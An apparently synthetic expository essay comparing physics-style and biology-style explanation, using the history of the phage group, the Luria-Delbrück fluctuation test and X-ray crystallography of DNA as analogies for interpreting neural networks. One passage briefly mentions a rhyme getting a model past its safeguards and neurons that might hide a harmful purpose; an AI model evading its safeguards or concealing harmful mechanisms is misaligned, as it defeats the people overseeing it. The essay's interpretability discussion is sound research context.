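# Physicists in biology: what molecular and systems biology achieved, and what it suggests for a science of neural networks

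## Two ways of explaining, and why they are compared for neural networks

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets these numbers by making many small corrections as the network processes examples. The best-known networks today are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from huge collections of text to predict how a passage continues.

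The people who train these networks mostly cannot explain how the finished networks work. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei admitted this of his own company, Anthropic, which develops Claude, and called this ignorance "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". That is a slight overstatement. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that steam engines came before thermodynamics and helped to prompt it, and that aeroplanes did the same for aerodynamics. Still, the builder of a steam engine could say what the piston was for, whereas the developer of a language model usually cannot say what any given number in it is for.

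Researchers who want to close this gap disagree about what an explanation will look like. Simon and colleagues expect a mathematical theory of training modeled on physics, which they propose to call learning mechanics. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) instead compares training to evolution. Evolution produces intricate organisms from simple principles, and a short training algorithm likewise produces intricate machinery inside a model. Joshua Batson, a coauthor, told *MIT Technology Review* that such work is "very much a biological type of analysis" and unlike mathematics or physics (also quoted in Futurism's *Scientists Now Studying AI as a Novel Biological Organism*).

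Simon and colleagues want learning mechanics to be the physics of neural networks and mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the internal mechanisms of trained networks, to be their biology. They want each to help the other. It is unclear how much either can deliver, or how soon. A few general laws may tell people most of what they need to know about a network, or people may have to work out the mechanisms of each network individually. Both hopes draw on the history of science, and the two approaches were applied to the same material when physicists began moving into biology in the 1930s.

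### Physics-style and biology-style science

Physics-style science seeks a few general, quantitative laws from which one can predict many cases. The pressure of a gas is a good example. Picture a cubical box with sides of length L, and in it a molecule of mass m that flies at one wall with speed u. The molecule bounces back and so delivers a push (strictly, a change of momentum) of 2mu. It returns to the same wall after a time 2L/u, which makes its average force on the wall mu²/L. Add up the forces from N molecules, divide by the area of the wall, and assume that the molecules favour no direction over another. The result is

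pV = ⅓ N m v²

where p is the pressure, V the volume of the box and v² the average of the molecules' squared speeds. Since temperature measures the average energy of this motion, it follows that a gas at constant temperature doubles its pressure when its volume halves.

A litre of ordinary air holds about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, but the calculation uses none of their positions. It works for helium as well as for nitrogen. It fails when the gas is so dense that the molecules' size and mutual attraction begin to matter, and physicists know roughly where that happens. *Interpretability through two lenses*, a post of August 2025, uses the gas, in which a few variables sum up very many jostling parts, as its example of what to hope for with language models. John Hopfield, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, had argued similarly in 1982. His example, as given in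 Physics Today's *Nobel Prize highlights neural networks' physics roots*, was that all materials conduct sound, whatever the details of the forces between their atoms, and that studying three or four atoms would reveal little about how sound waves arise.

Biology-style science identifies the parts of particular systems and how they work, case by case. A physiologist who explains how a kidney filters blood describes a mechanism, meaning parts and activities whose organisation produces the phenomenon. Each human kidney contains roughly a million small filtering units. Blood enters a unit through a knot of fine vessels with leaky walls. Blood pressure forces water, salts, sugar and waste through the walls, while blood cells and most proteins are too large to pass. The filtered fluid then runs down a long tube, where cells in the wall return the sugar and most of the water and salt to the blood.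 The rest leaves the body as urine.

Every step in the kidney's work obeys physics, and the first is little more than pressure pushing fluid through a sieve. But no general law requires a sieve. Insects instead have excretory tubes whose cells pump salts into the tubes, and water follows. The explanation of the kidney therefore does not carry over to other organs, or even to other animals' ways of doing the same job. It does help doctors work out what needs repair, since protein in a patient's urine gives them reason to suspect the sieve.

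*Interpretability through two lenses* quotes the physicist William Bialek, who calls physics in part "a search for principles that are simple and universal" and biology in part "a celebration of the complexity and diversity of life". Both descriptions are partial. A reader of the post objected that some biologists use the equations of statistical physics, and that physicists also study abrupt and untidy events such as freezing and other phase transitions. The objection is fair, and it is a reason to apply the labels to ways of working rather than university departments. For example, a physicist who spends ten years on one protein is doing biology-style science.

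The same reader's harder objection was that a gas law works because the details average out, while people who worry about AI safety often worry about a detail. If a one-sentence rhyme can get a model past its safeguards, a variable that averages over millions of numbers will not reveal that weakness. But an engineer deciding how large a network to train would gladly do without the details. Which style of explanation suits neural networks therefore depends partly on what the explanation is for.

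Biologists had a version of this argument two generations ago. Olby (1990), in *The Molecular Revolution in Biology*, recounts that Francis Crick, one of the two men who proposed the structure of DNA, wanted to explain "all biology in terms of physics and chemistry", level by level down to the atom. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr argued that study at every level, from the molecule to the species, is equally legitimate, and that biologists can usefully study the higher levels long before anyone fully understands the lower ones.

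### Genes, proteins and their control

Molecular biology explains living things through the structure and behaviour of their large molecules. Its founders did much of their work on bacteria, which are small single-celled organisms, and above all on *Escherichia coli*, which lives in the human gut and divides about every twenty minutes in good conditions. Some of them studied phages (short for bacteriophages), which are viruses that infect bacteria and are simpler still. A phage can reproduce only inside its host, but according to Olby, viruses were the smallest particles that could replicate with no help beyond the environment of a host cell.

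Proteins carry out most of the tasks in a cell. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and cells use twenty standard kinds. The chain folds into a shape that lets it do a particular job, such as speeding up one chemical reaction. The order of the amino acids largely determines this shape.

DNA is a much longer chain that carries four kinds of chemical unit, the bases, written A, C, G and T. A gene is a stretch of DNA whose sequence of bases specifies a product, usually a protein. The cell makes a protein from a gene in two steps. In transcription, it copies the gene into RNA, a close chemical relative of DNA. In translation, it uses this copy, the messenger RNA, as a guide for joining amino acids in the corresponding order. Gene expression is the whole process of making RNA, and usually protein, from a gene. Molecular biologists speak of the "information" in a gene.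 Olby notes that they took the term from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages.

A skin cell and a nerve cell from the same person carry practically the same genes, but they differ because they express different ones. Much of the control comes from transcription factors, which are proteins that bind to DNA and raise or lower a gene's expression. Each transcription factor is itself the product of a gene, which other transcription factors may regulate. A cell's genes and their regulatory effects on one another make up a gene regulatory network.

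### Weights, activations and training

A neural network is also a web of simple units. Researchers call the units neurons, after the nerve cells that inspired them, though each is only a small piece of arithmetic. A neuron takes in some numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products, and puts the sum through a fixed function f:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The function might, for instance, replace every negative sum with zero. The extra number b shifts the sum up or down, and people often count it among the weights. The result, a, is the neuron's activation, which becomes an input to neurons in the next layer. Weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations change with each input. Large language models have billions of weights.

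Training starts from random weights. The developer chooses a loss, a single number L that measures how badly the network does on its examples. For a language model the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that in fact came next. The training program then works out, for every weight, how much a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. The list of these slopes is the gradient, ∇L. Gradient descent moves all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss:

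θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here θ is all the weights together, t counts the steps, and the learning rate η sets the size of each step. The program repeats this update until the network performs well.

The rule contains nothing about grammar or arithmetic, yet the resulting network may be able to handle both. Amodei reports that Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and a pioneer of mechanistic interpretability, likes to say that such systems are grown more than they are built. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025), Martin Wattenberg of Harvard compares them to a tomato plant. The gardener has watered it and weeded around it but still does not know how it works.

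Researchers look for features and circuits inside the grown network. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents internally. A circuit is a set of connected features or components that carries out one computation. In Amodei's example from networks that classify images, one neuron responds to wheels and another to cars, and the car neuron uses signals that there are wheels in the lower part of the picture. Such clear cases are rare, because many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things, and a single feature may be spread over many neurons. Lindsey and colleagues compare features to the cells of an organism, but warn that the notion of a feature remains fuzzy, while biologists can say exactly what a cell is.

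Olah (2021), in a set of notes he labelled rough, *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning*, compared gene networks to neural networks because genes, like artificial neurons, excite and inhibit one another. He cautioned that many of the methods biologists use on gene networks assume that each gene has few connections, whereas neural networks are densely connected by default.

### Why reading the weights is not enough

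AI researchers can observe their networks more easily than neuroscientists can observe brains. In Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, the computer scientist David Bau says that it can take five years to look at a handful of neurons in an animal, but only a few minutes to look at billions of signals in an artificial network. Simon and colleagues add that researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient during training, and that they know the exact rule by which the weights change. In Harvard's *'A beautiful puzzle'*, Thomas Fel, who studies networks that interpret images, prefers the term "glass box" to the usual "black box" because all the numbers are visible and only their meaning is unknown.

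Inspecting a neural network's weights does not reveal what they mean. Suppose that the weight between two neurons is 0.37. The second neuron then receives 0.37 times the activation of the first. What this contributes to the network's behaviour depends on what makes the first neuron active, and so on the weights in all the layers before it, and also on what later layers do with the second neuron's activation. Swapping two neurons within a layer, along with all their connections, even produces a different table of numbers for a network that behaves identically. Simon and colleagues therefore attribute the difficulty to complexity rather than opacity.

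Anyone who has a language model's weights can run the model and compute the probability it gives to each possible next word after a given text. But each run covers only one text, so a developer still doesn't know how the model will respond to texts that nobody has tried, or which weights to change to fix a fault.

Researchers also disagree about how opaque neural networks are. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the AI start-up Goodfire, argued that much of the opacity comes from bad tools and a failure of imagination. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes his example, a neuron that responded to both the faces of foxes and the fronts of cars. The combination looked arbitrary, but Cammarata reinterpreted the neuron as a detector of pointy objects. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that such interpretations can guarantee a complete picture, even if each one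 is reliable, because a neuron with an innocent meaning might serve a harmful purpose in combination with others.

### Nine cases from biology

Biologists have faced similar difficulties with genes, cells and nervous systems. Nine episodes bear on what each style of science can be expected to deliver:

1. The phage group, which grew out of work on viruses that the physicist Max Delbrück began in 1938: could physicists find out what a gene is by studying the simplest organism available?
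2. The structure of DNA, 1953: did physics contribute its theories, or mainly its instruments?
3. The genetic code and the central dogma, 1950s and 1960s: how far could theorists get ahead of experiment?
4. The lac operon, a group of bacterial genes, 1961: what does a full account of one small regulatory system look like, and does it carry over to others?
5. Bacterial chemotaxis (how bacteria steer towards food) and network motifs, from the late 1990s: do living networks share general principles of design?
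6. The wiring diagram of a worm's nervous system, 1986, and the human genome, 2001 to 2003: how much does a complete list of parts explain?
7. The inference of gene networks from large datasets, from about 2000: can statistical methods recover who regulates whom?
8. Drug discovery since 1950: does more knowledge of mechanisms make it cheaper to intervene in them?
9. The radio and the microprocessor, 2002 and 2017: would biologists' methods succeed on machines that engineers already understand?

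## The phage group: physicists looking for the gene, 1932 to 1952

In the early 1930s, geneticists could work out the order of genes along a chromosome, one of the threadlike bodies in a cell's nucleus, by crossing fruit flies and counting the offspring. But they did not know what a gene was made of or how it was copied when a cell divided.

Max Delbrück came to the problem from quantum mechanics. According to Engineering and Science's *Delbruck*, a profile published when he won a Nobel Prize in 1969, he took his doctorate in 1930 with a thesis on the bonding of the lithium molecule. In about four years he worked with or under seven past or future winners of the Nobel Prize in physics.

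In an August 1932 lecture in Copenhagen called "Light and Life", Niels Bohr said that physicists need two pictures of light, as waves and as particles, although no single experiment shows both at once. He suspected that life might be similar. Tracking every atom in an animal would disturb it so much that it died, so nobody could ever have a complete physical account of a living animal. Biologists might then have to accept life as a basic fact, just as physicists had accepted the quantum. Delbrück hoped that close study of the gene would reveal a similar paradox.

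### The X-ray estimate of a gene's size

Delbrück moved to Berlin in 1932, and from 1934 a small group of physicists and biologists met there, mostly in his mother's house. Their best-known work was a paper by Nikolai Timoféeff-Ressovsky, Karl Zimmer and Delbrück (1935), *Über die Natur der Genmutation und der Genstruktur* ("On the Nature of Gene Mutation and Gene Structure"). Timoféeff-Ressovsky, a Russian geneticist, supplied results from fruit flies he had exposed to X-rays, which cause mutations (heritable changes in genes). Zimmer analysed the radiation's effects, and Delbrück proposed a model of the gene.

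Zimmer asked how many "hits" it takes to change a gene. If one is enough, then a dose D of radiation that falls on a number of genes, a, should change

x = a(1 − e^(−kD))

of them, where k is a constant. At low doses this is close to a straight line, so twice the dose gives twice the mutations. If a gene needed two hits, twice the dose would at first give four times the mutations. The flies fitted the one-hit formula. X-rays and the more energetic gamma rays also produced the same number of mutations whenever they produced the same number of ionisations, the events in which radiation knocks an electron out of an atom. Zimmer concluded that a hit was a single ionisation, or a similar disturbance of one atom.

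Delbrück then calculated how dense the ionisations had to be to produce a mutation. He used one that changes the flies' eye colour from the normal red to a paler shade called eosin. A dose of 6,000 units produced it in about one of every 7,000 sex cells, so a dose of some 42 million units should make it nearly certain. Such a dose causes about one ionisation for every thousand atoms, since a cubic centimetre of tissue holds about 10²³ atoms and would undergo about 10²⁰ ionisations.

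Delbrück inferred from this figure only that the energy of a hit dissipates more slowly than it might. He had expected one ionisation for every ten or hundred atoms. Schrödinger (1944) used the figure in *What is Life* to infer the size of a gene, and credited the inference to Delbrück. The argument is that if one ionisation per thousand atoms is enough, the target must contain about a thousand atoms, which would fill a cube about ten atoms wide.

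This was a large underestimate. A gene of 1,000 base pairs, which is not long, contains more than 60,000 atoms. The arithmetic was sound, but treating the target as the whole gene was a guess. The calculation gives the volume in which an ionisation can cause one particular mutation, but a gene can mutate in many places, and the target for one change may be a small part of it. The target also need not match the boundaries of anything in the cell, since energy can travel from the atom that was hit before it does any damage. History of Information's *Timofeeff-Ressovsky Publishes One of the Key Conceptual Papers in the Early History* notes that such calculations assumed a spherical target.

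### Schrödinger and the "other laws"

Few biologists had read the 1935 paper when Erwin Schrödinger, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, built his short book around it. He was puzzled by the permanence of genes. The averages behind a gas law are reliable only because the molecules are so numerous. A count of n independent molecules typically departs from its average by about √n, which is a negligible fraction of the molecules in a litre of air but about 3 per cent of a thousand molecules. Yet a gene that Schrödinger took to have a thousand atoms or fewer had given members of the Habsburg family the same misshapen lower lip for centuries, even though it was kept at body temperature.

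Schrödinger's explanation, which he took from Delbrück, was that a gene is a molecule. According to quantum mechanics, a molecule's atoms can settle only into certain arrangements. To get from one stable arrangement to another they must cross an energy threshold, W, and heat can push them over it only if enough energy happens to gather in one spot. The average waiting time is

t = τ e^(W/kT)

Here T is the absolute temperature, kT is the typical energy of heat motion (this k is Boltzmann's constant, not Zimmer's k), and τ is roughly the time of one atomic vibration, between 10⁻¹⁴ and 10⁻¹³ seconds. Because W appears in the exponent, a small change in W changes the wait greatly. The wait is a tenth of a second when W is 30 times kT, and 30,000 years when W is 60 times kT. A spontaneous mutation is one of these rare crossings.

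That argument needs no new physics, and the idea that the gene is a stable molecule has survived. But Schrödinger also thought that order in ordinary physics comes from averaging over disorder, whereas in an organism the order of a few molecules produces the order of the whole. He therefore expected living matter to obey all the known laws and also some still undiscovered "other laws of physics". In a 1989 review for the *London Review of Books*, the historian Daniel Kevles stresses that Schrödinger meant physical laws and nothing mystical.

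### The fluctuation test

Delbrück had moved to Caltech in 1937 on a Rockefeller Foundation grant, and there he and the biologist Emory Ellis measured how phages multiply. In 1940 he met Salvador Luria, an Italian physician who, according to the genetics blog Genes to Genomes, had come across the 1935 paper while studying radiology and dabbling in physics in Rome. *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance* (Luria and Delbrück, 1943) is the clearest example of what a physicist's habits could do for biology.

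If one adds phage to a cloudy culture of *E. coli*, the bacteria burst and the liquid clears within hours. Some hours or days later it often turns cloudy again. A few bacteria have survived, and their descendants are resistant to the phage. Biologists had argued for twenty years about where the resistance comes from:

- **Acquired immunity.** Every bacterium has the same small chance of surviving an attack, and a survivor becomes immune and passes the immunity on.
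- **Prior mutation.** A few bacteria have become resistant by chance before they meet any phage, and the phage merely kills the others.

Testing individual bacteria cannot settle this, because a survivor's offspring are resistant on either hypothesis. Luria and Delbrück first tried to find out whether the proportion of resistant bacteria rises as a culture grows, as it should if mutations keep occurring. Their results varied wildly from day to day. They eventually realised that prior mutation predicts such large fluctuations, and that sloppy technique was not the cause.

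Suppose someone grows many separate cultures, each from a few bacteria, adds phage to them all, and counts the survivors. If immunity is acquired, the survivors in each culture are a random sample of a very large population. The number of survivors per culture then follows the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. Its variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equals its mean. With a mean of 25, about two-thirds of the cultures would have between 20 and 30 survivors.

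If mutations happen before the phage arrives, the survivors come in families, each descended from one mutant. A bacterium that mutates just before the phage arrives leaves one or two resistant cells, but one that mutates ten generations earlier leaves about a thousand (2¹⁰). Early mutations are rarer because the culture contains fewer bacteria then, but each produces a proportionally larger family, so every generation contributes equally to the long-run average. In any limited set of cultures, though, most have had no early mutation and a few have had one. Luria and Delbrück compared this to a slot machine, which usually pays out less than its average and occasionally far more.

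They could also calculate the mutation rate. Let a be the chance that a bacterium mutates per unit of time, where the unit is the division time divided by ln 2. In these units a culture grows as N(t) = N₀eᵗ. In a short interval dt the expected number of mutations is aN dt, and adding up the intervals gives

m = a(Nt − N₀)

where m is the average number of mutations per culture, and N₀ and Nt are the numbers of bacteria at the start and end. Mutations are independent of one another even though the resistant bacteria are not. The number of *mutations* therefore does follow the Poisson distribution, and the proportion of cultures without any is

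p₀ = e^(−m)

This formula needs only the number of cultures with no survivors, so it does not matter how large the resistant families grew.

In their Experiment 23, Luria and Delbrück grew 87 cultures, each of a fifth of a cubic centimetre, and tested all the bacteria in them:

| Resistant bacteria in the culture | Number of cultures |
|---|---|
| 0 | 29 |
| 1 | 17 |
| 2–5 | 12 |
| 6–20 | 11 |
| 21–100 | 12 |
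| 101–500 | 6 |

The mean number of survivors per culture was 28.6, and the variance was about 6,400. If immunity were acquired, the variance would have been about 29, and the chance of a given culture having no survivors would have been less than one in a trillion, but a third of the cultures had none. To rule out the counting method as the cause of the scatter, Luria and Delbrück also took ten samples from a single culture. These had a mean of 16.7 and a variance of 15, as random sampling predicts.

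Of the 87 cultures, 29, or one-third, had no survivors, so m = ln 3 = 1.10. Each culture had grown from at most a few hundred bacteria to 2.4 × 10⁸, so N₀ is negligible and the mutation rate is a = 1.10/(2.4 × 10⁸), or about 0.46 × 10⁻⁸ (the published value is 0.47 × 10⁻⁸). Multiplying by ln 2 gives 0.32 × 10⁻⁸ per division cycle, or roughly one mutation to resistance in 300 million division cycles.

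The theory did not fit the data perfectly. A second method, which uses the average number of survivors, gave a mutation rate about five times as high for the same experiment, and the counts in almost every experiment varied more than the theory predicted. Luria and Delbrück attributed both discrepancies to an excess of early mutations. But the two hypotheses made such different predictions that a rough theory was enough to choose between them. Luria and Delbrück limited their claim to the one virus and strain they had studied, and warned that the similarity to gene mutations in higher organisms might be "merely a formal one".

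The argument is in the style of physics because it ignores nearly everything about the bacterium. It does not depend on what a mutation is or how it keeps the phage out, and the same mathematics applies to any organism that reproduces from a single parent. According to a footnote, the theory was Delbrück's and the experiments were Luria's. With the theory, Luria knew what to count and could use as evidence what had looked like bad data.

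### A shared organism

Physicists had worked out much of quantum mechanics on hydrogen, the simplest atom, and Delbrück wanted a similarly simple system for studying heredity. Phages were cheap to grow, multiplied quickly, and were easy to count. A single phage on a plate covered with bacteria leaves a clear spot, or plaque, as its descendants kill the cells around it. Delbrück and Ellis used plaques to follow one round of infection. The count stayed level for about half an hour and then rose sharply, because each infected cell had burst and released dozens of new phages at once. Bacteria were similarly convenient for studying mutation. Since phage kills every sensitive cell, Luria and Delbrück could search more than a hundred million bacteria for resistant ones on a single plate.

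At first each laboratory had its own phages, so their results were hard to compare. In 1944 Delbrück persuaded his colleagues to concentrate on seven, which they numbered T1 to T7, and to grow them on the same strain of *E. coli* under standard conditions. Most of the work was on T2 and T4. This made results comparable, but it also narrowed what the group saw, because the T phages kill their hosts promptly, whereas some other phages can lie dormant in a bacterium for many generations. Delbrück long doubted that dormant phages existed, and it was mainly researchers in Paris who worked out how they behave.

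From 1945, a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor, on Long Island, taught newcomers the methods. Engineering and Science describes the course as indispensable for anyone who wanted to be considered a phage biologist. It also says Delbrück sped up publication by taking colleagues to a marine laboratory, locking them up with pencils and paper, and letting them out three days later with finished manuscripts. The group grew slowly at first. Eight people came to its 1947 meeting in Nashville, but by 1969 the annual meetings drew hundreds.

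The phage group drew about as many recruits from the biological sciences as from the physical sciences in the years up to 1953, according to the biographical memoir *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück*. Schrödinger's book probably attracted a good share of the physicists. Kevles quotes the French geneticist François Jacob, who remembered that many young physicists after the war were disgusted by the military use of atomic energy, and that the book gave their move into biology "a certain legitimacy". The book also attracted biologists, including James Watson, who said that its portrait of Delbrück as a legendary figure was his main reason for joining the group.

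### DNA as the genetic material

Counting plaques could show how phages multiply and mutate, but not which molecule their genes are made of. The first strong evidence about what genes are made of came from outside the group. In 1944 Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty, medical researchers in New York, were studying the bacteria that cause pneumonia. An extract from a virulent strain could turn a harmless strain virulent, and the change was heritable. They purified the extract and found that it still worked after treatment with enzymes that digest protein or RNA, but not after treatment with enzyme preparations that broke down DNA.

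Many biologists remained unconvinced. Most chemists thought DNA, with its four bases, was too monotonous to specify anything, while proteins were known to be varied. Sceptics could therefore suppose that a trace of protein had survived the purification. Delbrück and Luria knew of the result but did not change their experiments because of it.

Alfred Hershey, a founding member of the phage group, had trained in chemistry and bacteriology. In 1952 he and his assistant Martha Chase obtained similar evidence from phage T2, which consists almost entirely of protein and DNA. Protein contains sulphur but practically no phosphorus, and the reverse is true of DNA. Hershey and Chase grew one batch of phage with radioactive sulphur and another with radioactive phosphorus, and let each infect bacteria. A kitchen blender then tore the phages off the outside of the cells, and a centrifuge collected the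 cells at the bottom.

About four-fifths of the sulphur came off with the empty phage coats. Most of the phosphorus stayed with the bacteria, which produced new phages as usual. The new phages contained at least 30 per cent of the parents' phosphorus and less than 1 per cent of their sulphur. Hershey and Chase concluded cautiously that the protein played no role in multiplication inside the cell and that DNA played some role.

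This was chemically weaker evidence than Avery's, since a fifth of the sulphur had stayed with the cells, but it persuaded more people. Eight years of further work had made DNA a more plausible candidate for the genetic material, and the phage group trusted an experiment on its own organism. Watson and Crick published their model of DNA's structure the following year.

### What physics contributed

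Nobody found a new law of physics in living things during these twenty years. Delbrück had looked for a paradox like wave-particle duality, but ordinary chemistry turned out to be enough to explain how genes work. In the early 1950s he left phage research to others and began studying how a fungus responds to light.

Probably few of the others had shared his hope. Max Perutz, a chemist who directed the Cambridge laboratory where much of the later work took place, thought that few molecular biologists, even those who had come from physics, cared much about Schrödinger's deep question. Kevles agrees that what the physicists brought was analytical attitudes and techniques, which they used to solve problems at the laboratory bench. Schrödinger also made a mistake about biology. He wrote that chromosomes contain both the plan of the organism and the means to carry it out, but the means are elsewhere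 in the cell. The biologist Sydney Brenner, in a passage quoted in a bibliographical entry on *What is life?*, called this "Schrödinger's fundamental error".

The biophysicist Rob Phillips defends Schrödinger's programme in *Schrödinger's What Is Life? at 75* (2021), an essay for the book's anniversary. He argues that the programme is unfinished rather than failed. He takes "accounting for" life to mean deriving what organisms do, in numbers, from underlying principles, as quantum theory did for the spectrum of hydrogen, which had been only a list of measured wavelengths. Phillips expects that a similar account of how cells use energy to maintain their order will require new physics. He may be right, but the search for the gene succeeded without new physics.

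Prestige also mattered. *Physics and the emergence of molecular biology* (Keller, 1990) describes the history in its subtitle as one of "cognitive and political synergy", and the political part is easy to overlook. Once a founder of quantum mechanics had called heredity a problem for physicists, young physicists could work on it without seeming to abandon serious science. Jacob, who worked in the field, made the same point in his remark about legitimacy.

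Nicolas Rashevsky's career shows that prestige and mathematics were not enough on their own. A Ukrainian-born physicist at the University of Chicago, he set out in the 1930s to build a mathematical biophysics modeled on theoretical physics. For example, he treated a dividing cell as a sphere through which substances diffuse, and calculated the size at which the resulting forces would make it unstable and split it in two. When he presented this work at Cold Spring Harbor in 1934, the geneticist Charles Davenport objected that most cells are not spheres, and Rashevsky replied that one has to solve the simple cases first.

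Delbrück would have agreed with the reply. But he had looked for a simple organism, whereas Rashevsky simplified on paper. Biologists could seldom measure the quantities in Rashevsky's equations. Rashevsky founded a journal in 1939 and trained students, but few experimental biologists used his results. His influence was greater elsewhere. In 1943 his journal published a paper by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts that treated nerve cells as simple logical units, and the artificial neuron descends from their model.

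## The structure of DNA and the instruments that came from physics

Few biologists used Rashevsky's equations, but many came to depend on machines that physicists had built. Olby considers X-ray crystallography, which relied on such machines, physics' most important contribution to molecular biology. If he is right, the instruments of physics mattered more to the field than its ideas.

Warren Weaver, a mathematician, directed the natural sciences programme of the Rockefeller Foundation, a large American charity, and from 1933 he steered the foundation's money towards biology. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, his essential idea was to use the better-developed tools of physics and chemistry to answer open questions about life. Weaver first called the programme "vital essences", then "experimental biology". The Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report 1938* (1938) introduced a third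 name, molecular biology, for a new science that studied the smallest parts of the cell with "delicate modern techniques".

The Foundation set aside $2.83 million for the natural sciences that year, nearly all of it for biology. William Astbury, who studied wool fibres with X-rays at the University of Leeds, received $51,000 over five years. The University of Rochester received $35,000 so that its physicists could run their cyclotron, a particle accelerator, at night to make radioactive atoms for biologists.

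Weaver later explained why he thought living things were difficult to study. Physics could handle problems with a few variables, and problems with billions of variables that average out, as in a gas. An organism has an intermediate number of variables that nobody can separate, so one cannot take out a heart and study it alone, as one can with the spring of a watch.

Several instruments let biologists make new kinds of measurements. The ultracentrifuge spins a solution so fast that large molecules sink through it, and their speed helps to determine their weight. Electrophoresis uses an electric field to pull proteins through a liquid, which separates them because they carry different charges. Isotopic tracers are atoms recognisable by their radioactivity or unusual weight. They let biochemists follow digested food after it mixed with the same compounds already in the body, where they had previously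 lost track of it. The electron microscope let biologists see viruses, most of which are too small to see with a light microscope.

At first only a few laboratories had each machine. Rheinberger (2012), in *Internationalism and the History of Molecular Biology*, points out that people had to travel to the instruments, and that physicists, chemists and biologists usually had to work together to run them. The machines began to spread widely only in the late 1950s.

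The instruments stayed in use after some of the theories based on their results had been abandoned. As Olby recounts, ultracentrifuge results suggested to Theodor Svedberg, in Uppsala, that all proteins consist of standard subunits. Astbury took the first X-ray photographs of DNA and noticed that its units are about as far apart as those of a protein chain. He speculated that this match was the key to how genes copy themselves. His measurement of the spacing was good, but his theory and Svedberg's were both wrong.

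### What an X-ray pattern records

A wave cannot reveal details much finer than its wavelength. Visible light has a wavelength of about 5,000 ångströms (an ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre), but neighbouring atoms in a molecule are only one or two ångströms apart. X-rays with a wavelength of about 1.5 Å can reveal details this small, but no lens can focus them into an image of a molecule, so crystallographers have to calculate the image from the scattered rays.

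They start with a crystal, in which a vast number of identical molecules sit in a regular array, and shine a narrow beam of X-rays through it. Electrons in the atoms scatter the rays in all directions. In most directions the scattered waves are out of step and cancel one another. Where they are in step, they leave a spot on the film. For layers of atoms a distance d apart, this happens when

nλ = 2d sin θ

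where λ is the wavelength, n is a whole number, and 2θ is the angle between the original beam and the scattered one. Widely spaced layers therefore produce spots near the centre of the film, and closely spaced layers produce spots further out.

The positions of the spots give the distances at which the crystal repeats. To find the atoms within one repeat, crystallographers need to add up waves, one for each spot. In one dimension, with a repeat of length a, the density of electrons at position x is

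ρ(x) = (1/a) Σ F(h) cos(2πhx/a − φ(h))

where h numbers the spots, F(h) is the height of each wave, and φ(h) is its phase, which fixes where its crests fall. The brightness of a spot gives F², and so F. But film does not record φ, and without it nobody knows how to line up the waves. This is the phase problem. For a molecule with a few atoms, a crystallographer can guess a structure and check it against the spots. Proteins have thousands of atoms.

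Max Perutz had been working on haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, since 1937. In 1953 he solved the phase problem by attaching mercury atoms at the same places on every molecule without disturbing the crystal. Mercury has 80 electrons and carbon has six, so the mercury changed the brightness of the spots enough to measure. If P is the height of a wave from the protein alone, H from the mercury alone and C from both together, then

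C² = P² + H² + 2PH cos(α − β)

where α and β are the phases of the protein wave and the mercury wave. Perutz could measure P and C from two crystals, one without mercury and one with it. Comparing all the spots showed where the mercury was, which gave him H and β. That left only α. The cosine allows two values of α, and a second heavy atom in a different place shows which is correct.

Perutz's colleague John Kendrew used this method on myoglobin, a smaller protein that stores oxygen in muscle, and had a rough structure by 1958. An instrument from physics had produced a result typical of biology. Kendrew's team reported that the structure lacked almost all the regularity they had expected and was more complicated than any theory had predicted.

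### The double helix

Rosalind Franklin and her student Raymond Gosling, at King's College London, studied DNA fibres with X-rays. The long molecules in a fibre lie side by side but do not form a perfect crystal, so the diffraction pattern has fewer and blurrier spots than a crystal's. In *Molecular Configuration in Sodium Thymonucleate* (Franklin and Gosling, 1953) they described two forms of DNA and the conditions that change one into the other. The wetter B form gave the clearest photograph, now known as Photo 51.

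The spots in this photograph form an X. Seen from the side, a helix looks like a zigzag, with strokes that slant in two directions. Each set of parallel strokes scatters X-rays into a line of spots at right angles to the strokes, and the two lines cross to form the X.

The spacing of the spots gives the helix's dimensions. The spots lie in rows, and with X-rays of 1.54 Å the first row is about 2.6° from the beam. Putting θ = 1.3° into the formula for the layers gives d = 34 Å, the height of one full turn. A strong arc in the tenth row, about 26° from the beam, corresponds to a spacing of 3.4 Å. This is the distance from one unit of the chain to the next, so each turn contains ten units.

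Franklin also worked out that the phosphates, which form the backbone of the chain together with sugars, are on the outside. But the X-ray pattern did not show how the bases fit together inside. Francis Crick and James Watson, in Cambridge, tried to work this out by building models, as the chemist Linus Pauling had done for proteins. They used known bond lengths and angles and looked for an arrangement that agreed with the X-ray measurements.

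Some of those measurements were Franklin's, and Watson and Crick used them without her permission. Her colleague Maurice Wilkins showed Watson one of her photographs, and Perutz gave Crick a report that summarised her unpublished work. Crick inferred from the symmetry described in the report that DNA has two chains running in opposite directions. In *A Structure for Deoxyribose Nucleic Acid*, Watson and Crick (1953) wrote that they had not known the details of the King's College results. The historian Lynne Elkin objects that they knew enough of the details to find the structure.

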